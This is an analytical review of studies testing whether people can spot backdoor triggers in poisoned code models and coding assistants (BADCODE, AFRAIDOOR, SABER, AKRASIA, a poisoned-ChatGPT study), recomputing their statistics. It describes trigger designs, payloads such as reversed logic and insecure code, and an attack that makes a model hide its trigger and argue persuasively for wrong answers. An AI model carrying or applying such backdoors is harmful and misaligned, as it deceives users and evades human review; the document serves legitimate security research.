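In the Board's investigation, more than 80 developers helped to recheck 435 earlier commits, mostly from the university's researchers. They found 349 correct and 39 in need of fixing. The 39 seem to include the valid patch from the experiment because it was sent under a false name. Other developers had already corrected another 25. So roughly one commit in seven had been faulty, even though the researchers had sent nearly all of the commits in good faith and maintainers had accepted them.

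This is better evidence of the limits of kernel review than the three planted patches, because it covers far more code and nobody designed the faults to escape notice. It still gives no detection rate, because the Board didn't count the faulty patches that maintainers had rejected. It also includes faults of every kind, not only vulnerabilities.

### Deception with consent

Laboratory studies avoid much of this dispute by hiding only some of their purpose and using participants who have agreed to give their time and can stop whenever they like. Braz and colleagues did this in 2021, as did later experiments with poisoned coding assistants.

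The usual safeguard is a debriefing, in which the researchers explain afterwards what they concealed and why. In code review studies, a debriefing also improves the measurement, because researchers can ask participants what they noticed, as Braz and colleagues did. Wu and Lu could judge what the maintainers had noticed only from their emails.

Asking for consent still makes a study somewhat less realistic. Volunteers may be more interested in code review than the average developer, and they risk nothing if they approve bad code. A company could get closer to a field test by asking its developers to agree in advance to occasional planted flaws, without telling them when to expect one. The developers would review real work in their own codebase, although they would probably read it more suspiciously than usual for the first few weeks.

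## The BADCODE study of marked code-search results

The Linux maintainers and the laboratory reviewers had a chance to notice an actual flaw, but someone who audits a model's training data has to notice a trigger, which is usually harmless. Sun and colleagues gave this job to six students to test BADCODE, their attack on code search. The results show that BADCODE's triggers are much harder to find than an older kind. Sun and colleagues concluded that people can hardly recognise them, although one of the two groups of students did better than guessing.

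### How BADCODE marks code

A code search model takes a request in plain language, such as "return whether the given URI is valid", and ranks code snippets by how well they match it. BADCODE moves a vulnerable snippet up that ranking. The attacker chooses a word that often appears in requests, such as "file", and marks training examples whose descriptions contain it. The model learns to connect the mark with the word, so a vulnerable snippet with the same mark ranks higher whenever a request includes "file".

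The mark is a few letters added to the name of a function or variable. In one example from the paper, the variable "expired" becomes "expired_ite". The fixed version of the attack uses the same letters every time, and the mixed version picks from five sets of letters. On average, the fixed version lifted snippets from about the middle of the ranking to the top 11%, and the mixed version to the top 23%. Sun and colleagues present the mixed version as stealthier, which is supposed to make up for its weaker effect.

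The BADCODE study compared BADCODE with an attack from *You See What I Want You to See* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) that inserts several lines of logging code. In the printed example, a function that opens a Word document begins with a loop that would log a test message ending in five random letters, but the loop can never run.

### Six students and sets of 100 snippets

For each attack, the researchers took 100 clean snippets at random and added the trigger to 25 of them. The raters were six computer science undergraduates in their last two years who had no prior knowledge of backdoors. Three learned about backdoors in image models, where the trigger might be a small yellow square, and the other three learned about backdoors in text models. None of them saw an example in code. The students then went through a list of snippets and selected any they thought might contain a trigger. A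 snippet counted as flagged if at least two of the three raters in a group selected it.

| Raters taught about | Trigger | Precision | Detection rate | F1 | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images | Older logging code | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.413 |
| Images | BADCODE, mixed | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.218 |
| Images | BADCODE, fixed | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.218 |
| Text | Older logging code | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.698 |
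| Text | BADCODE, mixed | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.182 |
| Text | BADCODE, fixed | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.182 |

The paper gives a single kappa per group for BADCODE, which the table repeats for both versions.

Sun and colleagues say their method follows *Turn the Combination Lock* (Qi, Yao and colleagues, 2021), which built text backdoors by substituting words. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison*, a later paper on text backdoors, argues that earlier work had not directly or comprehensively tested with people whether the attacks were invisible.

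The marked snippets were clean code with a trigger added, so the study can't show whether a developer would notice the vulnerable code that the attack pushes up the ranking.

### Rebuilding the counts

Precision and detection rate are enough to recover the raw counts, because each set had 25 marked and 75 clean snippets. For the image group and the mixed version of BADCODE, a detection rate of 0.32 means 8 hits out of 25. Those 8 hits were 38% of all flags, so the group flagged about 21 snippets, and about 13 of those flags were false alarms. The same steps give the counts for the other rows.

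| Raters taught about | Trigger | Hits (of 25) | False alarms (of 75) | d′ | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images | Older logging code | 23 | 5 | 2.9 | < 0.001 |
| Images | BADCODE, mixed | 8 | 13 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Images | BADCODE, fixed | 8 | 11 | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| Text | Older logging code | 25 | 1 | 4.1 | < 0.001 |
| Text | BADCODE, mixed | 10 | 11 | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| Text | BADCODE, fixed | 10 | 8 | 1.0 | 0.002 |

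The d′ of 4.1 includes the correction of 0.5 per count because the detection rate is perfect. The p-values come from a two-sided Fisher's exact test, and each is the probability that someone who flagged the same number of snippets at random would get a result at least this unlikely.

By any of these measures, BADCODE is far harder to spot than the logging code. But the abstract's claim that it is more stealthy "by two times" on F1 (Sun and colleagues) doesn't mean much, because a rater who can't see the trigger still scores above zero, by an amount that depends on how many snippets they flag. Flagging everything would score 0.40, which is higher than the image group's score on both versions of BADCODE. Flagging 21 snippets at random would find about five of the marked ones and score 0.23. A score of 0.35 could therefore come from a rater with no skill who flags a lot, or from one with a little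 skill who flags selectively.

The counts also undermine the claim that the mixed version is stealthier. Each group caught as many marked snippets with the mixed version as with the fixed one. The mixed version scored a lower F1 only because the raters wrongly flagged two or three more clean snippets, which is a small benefit for a much weaker attack.

False alarms rose from 5 with the logging code to 13 with BADCODE in the image group, and from 1 to 11 in the text group. This is probably because raters learn from obvious triggers what to look for. After seeing a few pointless logging loops, they can ignore everything else. With BADCODE no such pattern stood out, so the students picked whatever looked strange. A clean snippet counted as a false alarm only if at least two raters picked it, so some ordinary code evidently looks suspicious to more than one person.

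### Better than guessing

The text group flagged 40% of the marked snippets in the mixed set and 15% of the clean ones, a gap that guessing would rarely produce. The gap was larger in the fixed set. Both gaps remain statistically significant after a standard correction for running four tests on BADCODE. They contradict Sun and colleagues' claim that BADCODE makes poisoned samples "indistinguishable from clean ones".

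The results for the image group are less clear. The group flagged 32% of the marked snippets in the mixed set and 17% of the clean ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. The group may still have been doing better than guessing, because the set had so few marked snippets. The data are compatible with anything from flagging marked snippets slightly less often than clean ones to flagging them 35 percentage points more often.

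Supporting a claim that a trigger is invisible takes enough judgements to rule out a modest ability to see it, and a score with a known chance level. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) comes closer to this with images. Its 20 raters, who had been told what backdoor triggers typically look like, saw groups of five images and had to pick the poisoned one. Guessing gives an error rate of 80%, and the raters' error rate was statistically indistinguishable from that. There were 200 groups for each dataset, so if every rater judged all of them, the result rests on 4,000 choices. Because raters had to pick exactly one image from each group, their willingness to flag images had no effect on the score.

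The same method would work with code, and it would have shown whether the image group could see BADCODE's triggers at all. It wouldn't measure how many false alarms an auditor would raise in a real dataset, because no auditor knows that exactly one snippet in five is poisoned.

### What the majority vote hides

The scores in both tables belong to panels of three students, and individual students may have done quite differently. Suppose each rater catches a marked snippet with probability p, independently of the others. The majority then catches it with probability

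3p² − 2p³

Majority voting pushes high rates up and low rates down. A majority rate of 92% corresponds to individual rates of about 83%, and a majority rate of 32% corresponds to about 38%. For mixed BADCODE, the false-alarm rate falls from about 26% for one rater to 17% for the panel. On these assumptions, the image group's d′ for the logging code would fall from 2.9 for the panel to 1.9 for a single student, and for mixed BADCODE from 0.5 to 0.3. A lone auditor would probably score lower on both attacks than the published results, and the difference between the attacks would be smaller.

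The kappa values give some idea of how much disagreement the vote concealed. On the logging code, the text group's panel made one mistake in 100 snippets. If the researchers calculated kappa over all 100, a value of 0.698 means that one of the three students disagreed with the other two on 15 to 20 snippets. For the image group, 0.413 means a split vote on 27 to 43. So even the "effortlessly" recognised trigger confused individual raters a fair amount. On BADCODE, the raters split on at least a third of the snippets.

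Sun and colleagues interpret the low agreement on BADCODE as a sign of stealth. This is partly reasonable, since people who can't see a trigger have little reason to agree. But agreement would also be low if one student had worked out the pattern and the other two hadn't. The vote would then discard that student's correct flags unless another student happened to flag the same snippets, even though an organisation checking its training data would care most about the student who found the pattern.

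An auditor also doesn't need to find every marked snippet, because anyone who noticed the same odd letters in the names of several unrelated functions could search the whole dataset for them. A detection rate of 32% might therefore be enough to expose the attack when it uses the fixed version. But the auditor would still have to work out which flags were correct. A quarter of the snippets the students reviewed were marked, compared with about 5% to 12% of the training examples in the attack itself. If 5% were marked and reviewers had the image group's detection and false-alarm rates for the mixed version, only about one flag in eleven would be correct.

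### Students who had never seen a code trigger

The paper repeatedly says that "developers" could or couldn't recognise the triggers, but its raters were undergraduates. It is unclear how much this matters. In experiments by Braz and colleagues, years of experience did little to predict who found vulnerabilities. But judging names is a different skill, and people who have read more code should know better which abbreviations are normal. They might catch more of BADCODE's marks and raise fewer false alarms about clean code that looks unfamiliar to a student.

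The lessons probably had a larger effect. Their examples, a yellow square on a photograph and an out-of-place word in a sentence, are both inserted foreign objects. The older attack's logging code fits that description much better than BADCODE's three extra letters in a variable name. The training therefore prepared the students better for the older attack, which may explain some of the difference in detection rates. Someone who had read about BADCODE would know to check the ends of names.

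The text group did better than the image group on all three sets. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because code is more like language than like pictures. They may be right, but each group had three people, and on each version of BADCODE the groups differed by two marked snippets and two or three clean ones. One unusually attentive student in the text group could have produced the whole difference.

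The results best describe people who know that triggers exist and are searching for them, but don't know what form they take. A developer copying a function from search results has no such warning and would presumably notice fewer triggers, while a data auditor who knows the current attacks might notice more.

Panels this small remain common. *AKRASIA* (2026), a paper on backdoors in code models that write out their reasoning, used two experienced developers and 35 samples in seven categories. With five samples per category, a single decision changes a developer's detection rate for that category by 20 percentage points. In *SteganoBackdoor* (2025), six doctoral students who had read the paper had unlimited time to find one poisoned sentence among 99 clean ones, and two of them found it. The paper more cautiously draws no conclusion from this, partly because the panel was so small and partly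 because one poisoned example in a hundred is already unrealistically many. By that standard, the one-in-four share in the BADCODE study strongly favors the raters.

### A larger study with the same design

Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, repeated the two-group design with 20 people. Their attack rewrites a common construction as a rarer one that does the same thing, for example by replacing a "for" loop with a "while" loop. The rarer style is the trigger. Because the attack adds nothing to the code, the only sign a reader could find is a slightly unusual way of writing something.

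Ten participants learned about image backdoors and ten about text backdoors. Each participant judged 450 examples, 50 for each of nine triggers. Six triggers were rewritings, and three came from earlier kinds of attack. A majority vote within each group of ten decided the label.

| Raters taught about | Trigger | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images | Dead code | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
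| Images | Letters added to a name | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Images | Rewritten code | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Text | Dead code | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Text | Letters added to a name | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Text | Rewritten code | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The remaining trigger, from the attack by Yang and colleagues, fell between dead code and the altered names.

The paper says that 25% of each set of 50, or "10 examples", carried a trigger, but 10 is 20% of 50. With 10 poisoned examples, every detection rate for a single trigger would be a multiple of 0.1. The published rates fit twelfths instead (0.67 is 8/12 and 0.92 is 11/12), so each set probably had 12 poisoned examples and 38 clean ones.

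On that assumption, a rater who flagged everything would score an F1 of 0.39, the same as the image group's score on the rewritten code. But the image group flagged only about 42% of the poisoned examples and 24% of the clean ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.5. The text group flagged 50% and 18%, for a d′ of about 0.9. If these rows pool all six rewritings, they cover 72 poisoned and 228 clean examples, and chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference between the poisoned and clean rates in either group (p is about 0.003 for the image group and far lower for the text group). As with BADCODE, people found the new trigger hard to see but sometimes detected it.

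Ye and colleagues argue that having far more participants than earlier studies makes their findings more reliable. The larger number helps less than it could have, because the majority vote reduces ten people's opinions of an example to one verdict. For each of the older triggers, the detection rate is still based on about 12 verdicts per group, so a single example changes it by eight percentage points. Scoring each participant separately would have shown how much people differ and whether anybody was good at the task. A vote among ten people can also end in a tie, and Ye and colleagues don't say how they treated ties. In the introduction, they call the participants "human experts", although these were people with computer science backgrounds who had been briefed on backdoors in another field.

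The text group again did better than the image group on every trigger. Each group had ten people, so a single attentive student is less likely to explain the difference. The result therefore lends some support to the idea that lessons about text transfer better to code.

The study by Ye and colleagues is also a rough replication of the BADCODE test. Its altered names work in the same way as BADCODE's, and it cites Sun and colleagues as the source of the technique. The newer groups caught 50% and 67% of these triggers, with d′ values of about 0.8 and 1.4, while the original groups caught 32% and 40%. The samples are small enough for chance to explain the difference. Participants in the newer study also judged nine kinds of trigger, so they may have become better at spotting odd code, or more tired. If anything, the newer results suggest that the original study made BADCODE look harder to detect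 than it is.

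## The AFRAIDOOR study and later searches for poisoned examples

Ye and colleagues included several older attacks in their test, among them AFRAIDOOR, by Yang and colleagues. Ye's two panels caught 58% and 75% of the AFRAIDOOR poisoned examples. Yang's team had earlier asked three software engineers to find such examples, and they caught 4.45% on average. Much of this gap probably comes from how the two teams ran and scored their tests, and only some from how visible the attack is.

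### A trigger that changes with every function

AFRAIDOOR hides its trigger in variable names. The attacker uses a small stand-in model to choose new names for the local variables of each poisoned function, looking for names that push the model towards the attacker's chosen label. The function still works. The names differ from one poisoned function to the next, so a reviewer has no single word or line to look for.

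Yang and colleagues compared AFRAIDOOR with two triggers from Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, both made of dead code. The "fixed" trigger is always the same statement, which would raise an exception if a random number between 0 and 1 were negative. The "grammar" trigger varies in wording but is always an "if" or "while" statement with an impossible condition, such as the sine of 1 being greater than 2, followed by an exception or a print statement.

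For each attack, the researchers poisoned 5% of a training set and drew a sample of 375 examples from it. The three engineers had at least four years of experience with Python, and each searched all three samples. They learned beforehand what data poisoning and backdoors are, but not what the triggers looked like.

The preprint gives these results for each engineer:

| Trigger | Engineer | Detection rate | "False positive rate" | Minutes to finish |
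| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AFRAIDOOR | 1 | 0% | 100% | 147 |
| | 2 | 6.67% | 95.00% | 120 |
| | 3 | 6.67% | 95.65% | 112 |
| | Mean | 4.45% | 96.99% | 126 |
| Fixed | 1 | 100% | 0% | 45 |
| | 2 | 100% | 6.25% | 17 |
| | 3 | 100% | 0% | 70 |
| | Mean | 100% | 2.08% | 44 |
| Grammar | 1 | 86.67% | 11.75% | 80 |
| | 2 | 80% | 21.43% | 40 |
| | 3 | 100% | 15.00% | 83 |
| | Mean | 88.89% | 16.06% | 67 |

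The detection rates are multiples of 6.67%, which implies 15 poisoned examples per sample. That is a little below 5% of the 375 examples in each sample, as can easily happen in a random draw. The researchers chose 375 with a sample size calculator, set to a 95% confidence level and a margin of five percentage points. That margin applies to a share of the whole sample, such as the share that is poisoned, but not to each engineer's detection rate, which depends on only 15 examples.

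In total, the three engineers made 2 out of a possible 45 finds for AFRAIDOOR, 45 out of 45 for the fixed trigger and 40 out of 45 for the grammar trigger.

### Searching instead of reading

The researchers' later interviews with the engineers help explain the perfect score on the fixed trigger. Engineer 1 was skimming the code when an exception-handling statement looked familiar. They went back, found that it had appeared three times, and used the editor's search function to find every other copy. Engineer 2 also used text search.

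A reviewer who overlooks the first ten copies of a repeated statement but recognises the next two can find the rest with one search and still score 100%, so the 100% doesn't represent 15 separate acts of noticing. With the grammar trigger, Engineer 2 knew that some snippets were suspicious but couldn't find the others just by searching and had to read the code again. That probably explains why this engineer missed three and took more than twice as long as with the fixed trigger.

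The engineers had nothing to search for in the AFRAIDOOR examples. Engineer 1 saw no common pattern and guessed: "Eventually I tend to label those with messy code as the poisoned ones." None of these guesses was right. After hearing how the attack works, Engineer 1 pointed out that the trigger is spread over many places, so a reviewer would have to read the whole program and keep it in mind.

Allowing text search was sensible because real auditors have it, but it means the study measures how repetitive a trigger is as well as how visible it is. To separate the two, researchers would have to show reviewers one snippet at a time and ask for a verdict on each before showing the next.

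The labels are repetitive too. When the model's task is to name functions, every poisoned function is labeled "Load data". An engineer who saw that name on 15 unrelated functions could have found them all as easily as the fixed trigger. None of the quoted interviews mentions labels, and Yang and colleagues don't say whether the engineers saw them. The engineers' near-total failure suggests they saw only the code.

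If so, the result is weaker evidence about auditing training data, the stated purpose of the test, because an auditor would normally have the labels too. It applies better to a later stage, when somebody submits a function containing the trigger to a trained model and there is no attacker's label to give the function away.

### A "false positive rate" of 97%

Yang and colleagues define their false positive rate as the percentage of clean samples that a participant wrongly flagged, which is the false-alarm rate. The figures for AFRAIDOOR can't be false-alarm rates, because engineer 1 would then have flagged all 360 clean snippets and none of the 15 poisoned ones. To do that, the engineer would have had to recognize the trigger perfectly but give the wrong answer for every snippet.

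The figures fit the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong. Engineer 2 found one poisoned snippet. If that engineer flagged 20 snippets, 19 of the flags were wrong, which is 95.00%. Engineer 3 also found one, and 22 wrong flags out of 23 would give 95.65%. Engineer 1 found none, so all of that engineer's flags were wrong. The fixed trigger results fit as well, since engineer 2's 6.25% is one wrong flag out of 16. No whole number of snippets out of 360 gives either 95.65% or 6.25%.

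The false discovery rates for the grammar trigger don't quite match the detection rates. Engineer 1 found 13 poisoned snippets, so one wrong flag would give a rate of 7.1% and two would give 13.3%, but the table has 11.75%. The other two engineers' figures are also one or two percentage points away from any value their detection rates allow. Reading the figures as false-alarm rates doesn't help, because 11.75% and 21.43% of 360 aren't whole numbers. The most likely explanation is a small counting error in the grammar results. The mean given for AFRAIDOOR is also 96.99%, although the three figures average 96.88%.

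On this reading, engineers 2 and 3 had false-alarm rates for AFRAIDOOR of 5.3% and 6.1%. They flagged few snippets, but only 4% to 5% of their flags were correct. About 4% of all the snippets were poisoned, so they did about as well as someone picking snippets at random, and their d′ is close to zero.

The correction therefore supports the claim that AFRAIDOOR is hard to see, and arguably makes that difficulty clearer. It also shows that the detection rate was low partly because the engineers flagged so little.

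There were also too few poisoned snippets to show that the engineers had no ability to tell them from clean ones. If the 45 verdicts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 0.5% to 15%. With a false-alarm rate of 6%, a detection rate of 15% gives a d′ of about 0.5, which is what the weaker group of students scored on the mixed version of BADCODE.

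### Finishing times and p-values

The engineers took almost three times as long to search for AFRAIDOOR as for the fixed trigger, and 88% longer than for the grammar trigger. (In the preprint's summary of this result, the percentage is still a placeholder, "xx%".) Yang and colleagues interpret the extra time as a sign that AFRAIDOOR's poisoned examples are harder to detect.

The times are hard to interpret because the engineers stopped for different reasons with each kind of trigger. They could stop looking for the fixed trigger once the text search had returned every copy, but with AFRAIDOOR, where Engineer 1 looked the longest and found nothing, they could only decide that they had looked long enough.

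Finishing time is more useful for estimating how long an audit would take. The engineers averaged 20 seconds per snippet on AFRAIDOOR, compared with 7 seconds on the fixed trigger. The full training set had 300,000 examples, so one person working at the slower pace would need about 1,700 hours to read it. These results suggest that person would find very few of the poisoned examples.

Yang and colleagues report that the differences in both times and detection rates are statistically significant, with p below 0.01 on a Wilcoxon rank-sum test. This test puts all the values from two groups in order and asks how often chance alone would separate the groups so well. With three values in each group, there are 20 equally likely ways to divide the six ranks:

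6! / (3! × 3!) = 20

Every AFRAIDOOR time was longer than every time in the other group, which is the most extreme result possible. The opposite result would be just as extreme, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. A common approximation for larger samples gives about 0.05. Even comparing the three AFRAIDOOR times with all six of the others gives 0.024. The researchers may have run the test on individual snippets, but they don't say so.

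The difference in detection rates, 2 finds out of 45 against 40, is clear without a statistical test. The difference in search times is less certain. All three engineers were slowest on AFRAIDOOR, faster on the grammar trigger and fastest on the fixed one, and three people would agree on an order by chance only once in 36 times. That is reasonable evidence of a real difference, but the paper doesn't give the order in which they searched the samples. If all three started with AFRAIDOOR and finished with the fixed trigger, they may have got faster with practice.

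### Why a later study found far more

The study's other results suggest that 12 of the 50 examples were poisoned. If so, the precision and detection rates that Ye and colleagues report for AFRAIDOOR are consistent with 7 hits and 6 false alarms for the group that had learned about image backdoors, and 9 hits and 5 false alarms for the group that had learned about text backdoors.

| | Three engineers | Image group | Text group |
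| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snippets | 375 | 50 | 50 |
| Share poisoned | 4% | 24% | 24% |
| Who decided | Each person | Vote of ten | Vote of ten |
| Poisoned snippets flagged | 4% | 58% | 75% |
| Clean snippets flagged | About 6% | 16% | 13% |
| d′ | About 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The engineers' last two figures leave out engineer 1, whose number of false alarms is unknown.

Both panels clearly did better than guessing (p is about 0.007 for the image group and 0.0001 for the text group). They also flagged over a quarter of what they saw, while engineers 2 and 3 flagged about one snippet in 17. If the panels had kept the same d′ but been as cautious as those two engineers, they would have caught about 36% and 58% of the poisoned snippets, so caution explains only part of the gap.

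The vote may explain much of the rest because, as with the BADCODE panels, voting can make a group look better than its members. If the ten members judged independently and a snippet needed six votes to be flagged, the image group's results would correspond to individuals who flagged 58% of the poisoned snippets and 40% of the clean ones, a d′ of only 0.5. Members of the text group would have a d′ of 0.7. If people with that ability were as cautious as the engineers, they would each find two or three of the 15 poisoned snippets. The engineers found none, one and one.

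This calculation probably overstates how much voting improved on individual judgement, because some snippets look odd to everybody, so the members' votes can't have been fully independent. But it shows that 4% and 75% don't have to come from people with very different abilities.

Several other differences could have contributed:

- The engineers had 375 snippets to get through and spent about 20 seconds on each, with only one in 25 poisoned. Engineers 2 and 3 both said that an even lower share would make the triggers very difficult to find.
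- The panels also judged a trigger that adds letters to a name, which may have taught them to check names. The engineers' other two samples contained dead code, which would have taught them to look for pointless statements.
- The names themselves may have been different. AFRAIDOOR checks that a new name is valid in the programming language, but not that it suits the function. Names that steer a model towards "Load data" might well be ordinary words, whereas a label such as "not defective" may lead to stranger ones. Ye and colleagues tested attacks on several tasks and describe AFRAIDOOR's names as sometimes incongruous, but they don't say which task supplied the snippets for the human test.

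Experience probably doesn't explain the difference. The engineers had at least four years of Python experience, while the panel members had computer science backgrounds, so if anything the engineers should have done better.

Each team also had an interest in its result. Yang and colleagues were testing their own attack, AFRAIDOOR, and Ye and colleagues wanted theirs to outperform it. Both teams found their own attack the hardest to spot. That doesn't make either result wrong, but a test by researchers with no attack to promote would be more convincing.

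The later study ranks AFRAIDOOR as easier to notice than the simpler trick of adding a few letters to a name, but a difference of one snippet between groups of 12 is far too small to support a ranking. The ranking is still plausible, because AFRAIDOOR renames all of a function's local variables, which gives a reader more chances to notice something wrong.

Together, the two studies suggest that most people can spot AFRAIDOOR's names slightly better than chance. The 4% and 75% figures both depend heavily on how readily the reviewers flagged code, so neither is a good estimate of how often a reviewer would catch the names in general.

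### Asterisks in a request

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, used the method of Yang and colleagues for a different kind of model. SABER poisons the small model that some coding tools use to turn a request into a step-by-step plan, which a larger model then follows when it writes the code. The trigger is a pair of asterisks around one word of the request, a common way to mark emphasis. The payload is a plan with a comparison reversed, so that code meant to return the largest number in a list returns the smallest.

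The researchers compared it with two older attacks that insert the meaningless word "bb" into a request, once or three times. Three graduate students who knew Python marked requests as poisoned or not. As in the AFRAIDOOR study, the students had learned about backdoors in general but not about these triggers.

| Trigger | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 | Mean detection | Mean time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
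| Asterisks (SABER) | 0% | 4.76% | 4.76% | 3.17% | 21 minutes |
| "bb" once | 85.71% | 80.95% | 90.48% | 85.71% | 13.67 minutes |
| "bb" three times | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9.67 minutes |

Jin and colleagues kept the detection rate and finishing time from the earlier study but dropped the false positive rate. They describe only poisoned samples, so there may have been no clean requests for the students to flag by mistake. The students evidently weren't flagging everything, because they passed nearly all of the requests with asterisks. But their 3.17% detection rate doesn't show whether they recognised those requests better than chance, because they might have flagged about 3% of clean requests too.

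The comparison also made the asterisks look harmless. According to the paper, each set of samples included the same request with all three triggers. A student who sees a request with "bb" and then the same request with one word emphasised instead will naturally take the second for the clean version. Including the unmodified request in each set would have made the test fairer.

The students had probably seen the asterisks too, but they had no reason to suspect them, since emphasis is common in requests to AI models and harmless in almost all of them. A reviewer who knew about SABER could find every emphasised word with a text search, though it would then be hard to separate the poisoned requests from the ordinary ones. AFRAIDOOR is stealthy in a different way, because even a reviewer who knows about it has to read every variable name with care.

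The plan might reveal the attack more easily than the trigger does. For example, a plan for finding the largest number contains a visible mistake if it says to update the result when the next number is "less than" the current one. The published illustration of the attacks shows only requests, and Jin and colleagues don't say whether the students also saw the plans. An auditor of the real training data would have both the requests and the plans, just as an auditor of AFRAIDOOR's data would have the labels.

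It isn't clear how many requests each student judged. The description lists 42 samples per attack, divided into groups of 14. But the detection rates are multiples of 4.76%, which fits 21 requests per student, and a rate of 80.95% is impossible with 14. If each student judged 21 requests, the students correctly detected SABER twice in 63 attempts.

The paper claims that the differences in finishing time are significant at p below 0.01, again from a rank-sum test on three people's times per attack, but the smallest two-sided p-value possible with samples of that size is 0.10. A later passage names another test and says that it assessed the quality of "Bash comments", which are unrelated to this study and presumably come from another paper. If each set mixed all three attacks, the students must have switched between them, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers timed each attack separately.

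### Checking the reasoning and the answer

The developers in *AKRASIA* had more to examine, because they could read a model's reasoning and answer as well as the prompt. The attack changes the user's prompt rather than the training data. It assumes that the attacker can alter the prompt before it reaches the model, for instance by running a service that offers to improve prompts. The attacker adds worked examples and instructions that make the model give a wrong answer whenever a certain piece of code or comment is present.

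The basic version does not hide this. One concealed version tells the model not to mention the trigger in its reasoning, and another also tells it to argue convincingly for the wrong answer. The two developers worked without AI tools and each judged five samples of every version, for a total of ten judgements per version.

| | Basic version | Concealed versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identified the trigger | 8 of 10 | 3 or 4 of 10 |
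| Noticed the wrong answer | 10 of 10 | 3 to 7 of 10 |
| Considered the reasoning sound | 1 of 10 | 7 or 8 of 10 |

Scoring the trigger and the answer separately improves on the other two studies. With the basic version, the developers noticed every wrong answer but identified the trigger only eight times, so in at least two cases they could tell that the answer was wrong without knowing what had caused it. That would be enough to avoid using a bad answer, but not to discover that a third party was tampering with the prompts.

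Concealment seems to work, although ten judgements are enough to detect only large effects. The drop from 10 noticed answers to 3 is very unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.003 on Fisher's exact test). The drop from 8 identified triggers to 3 is borderline (p = 0.07), and the drop to 4 could easily be chance (p = 0.17). These p-values are optimistic because both developers judged the same samples.

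*AKRASIA* reports in its abstract that the attack hides its trigger and reasoning from people in up to 80% of settings. That figure matches how often the developers accepted the reasoning as sound, but they missed the trigger in at most 70% of cases.

The developers missed the trigger surprisingly often. The altered prompt contains plain English instructions on which phrase to watch for and what to do when it appears, so a developer who read all of it should have found the trigger without any special skill. Either the developers skimmed the prompts or they didn't see them in full. If they skimmed, the study usefully shows that people overlook even explicit instructions in a long prompt. If they didn't see the full prompts, the number is weak evidence of whether the victim would notice.

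The human test also doesn't cover the attack's most alarming uses. Elsewhere, the researchers make models write code that installs a malicious package or sends the user's network address to a server. The developers seem to have judged only wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about code, since one of the versions they reviewed exists only for such questions. A line that installs an unfamiliar package might be easier to notice than a plausible wrong answer, because a reviewer can question the line without solving the problem.

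The 35 samples included five without a trigger and five in which the attack had failed. These ten could have shown how often the developers suspected a correct answer, but the discussion of the results compares only the versions of the attack. Without that rate, the perfect score on the basic version is hard to judge.

The design also can't show how much harm the persuasive reasoning does. The version that only hid the trigger fooled the developers more often than the versions that also argued for the wrong answer, but with so few samples, that may be chance. A third set of samples that showed the wrong answer with no reasoning would help settle this, because developers might check an unexplained answer more carefully than one with an argument.

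## Professional developers working with a poisoned assistant

In the trigger studies, participants knew that something was hidden in the code and had to say where. Developers who use a coding assistant are trying to finish a program, and nobody asks them to look for anything hidden. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) gave professional developers an assistant that suggested insecure code, then checked what ended up in their programs. Most of the developers who could ask the assistant to write code accepted what it wrote. It is harder to say how much of the insecure code in their programs was due to the poisoning.

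### What 238 people knew and trusted

Before the experiment, Oh and colleagues surveyed 238 people online. About nine in ten were students, but 83% had worked as paid programmers.

The survey included a security quiz that asked participants to pick out the vulnerable lines in two short pieces of code. One mismanaged a security key and the other misused AES, a standard encryption method. The results show that 98 people (41.2%) found the key-management flaw, 44 (18.5%) found the AES flaw, and 20 (8.4%) found both. If finding one flaw were unrelated to finding the other, about 18 people would have found both. So the quiz gives little sign of a general talent for spotting vulnerabilities and looks more like a test of two separate facts.

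Participants' self-reported security background correlated only weakly with their scores (0.18), but those who reported some security experience were more willing than the others to trust code from AI tools.

Trust also depended on the kind of tool. Just over half of participants (50.8%) often or always trusted suggestions from completion tools, which extend the line a developer is typing. Only 12.2% had that much trust in generation tools, which write code from a request in plain English. Participants who explained their distrust mostly complained about incorrect or unsuitable code, and only three mentioned security.

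Oh and colleagues asked in a follow-up email whether people knew about poisoning attacks, and 91.9% of those who answered did not. The paper doesn't say how many answered, but it must have been at least 37, the smallest group that can give that percentage. It wasn't the 59 people who replied to another emailed question, because no whole number out of 59 gives 91.9%.

This ignorance may matter less than it seems, because a developer who has never heard of poisoning can still reject an unsafe function call. The experiment tested whether developers reject such calls.

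### Three programming tasks with a hidden purpose

Oh and colleagues recruited 30 developers, who had an average of ten years' programming experience, from three companies. Twelve worked mainly in cybersecurity. The researchers split the developers into three groups of ten, with four security specialists in each, and spread each company's staff evenly across the groups. They don't say whether they otherwise assigned people at random.

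One group had a poisoned code-generation tool, another had a poisoned code-completion tool, and the third had no AI tool. All participants consented to screen recording, but none knew that the tools were poisoned or what the study was really about.

Each participant wrote three small pieces of Python, in random order:

- The encryption task was to store social security numbers safely. The poisoned suggestion wrote a fixed key into the program and chose ECB, a weak encryption mode that turns identical blocks of data into identical output and so leaves patterns visible.
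- The SQL task was to fetch student records from a database. The suggestion pasted the search term straight into the query, which allows SQL injection.
- The lookup task was to find the IP address of a website by running a system command. The suggestion ran the command in a way that lets an attacker add commands of their own.

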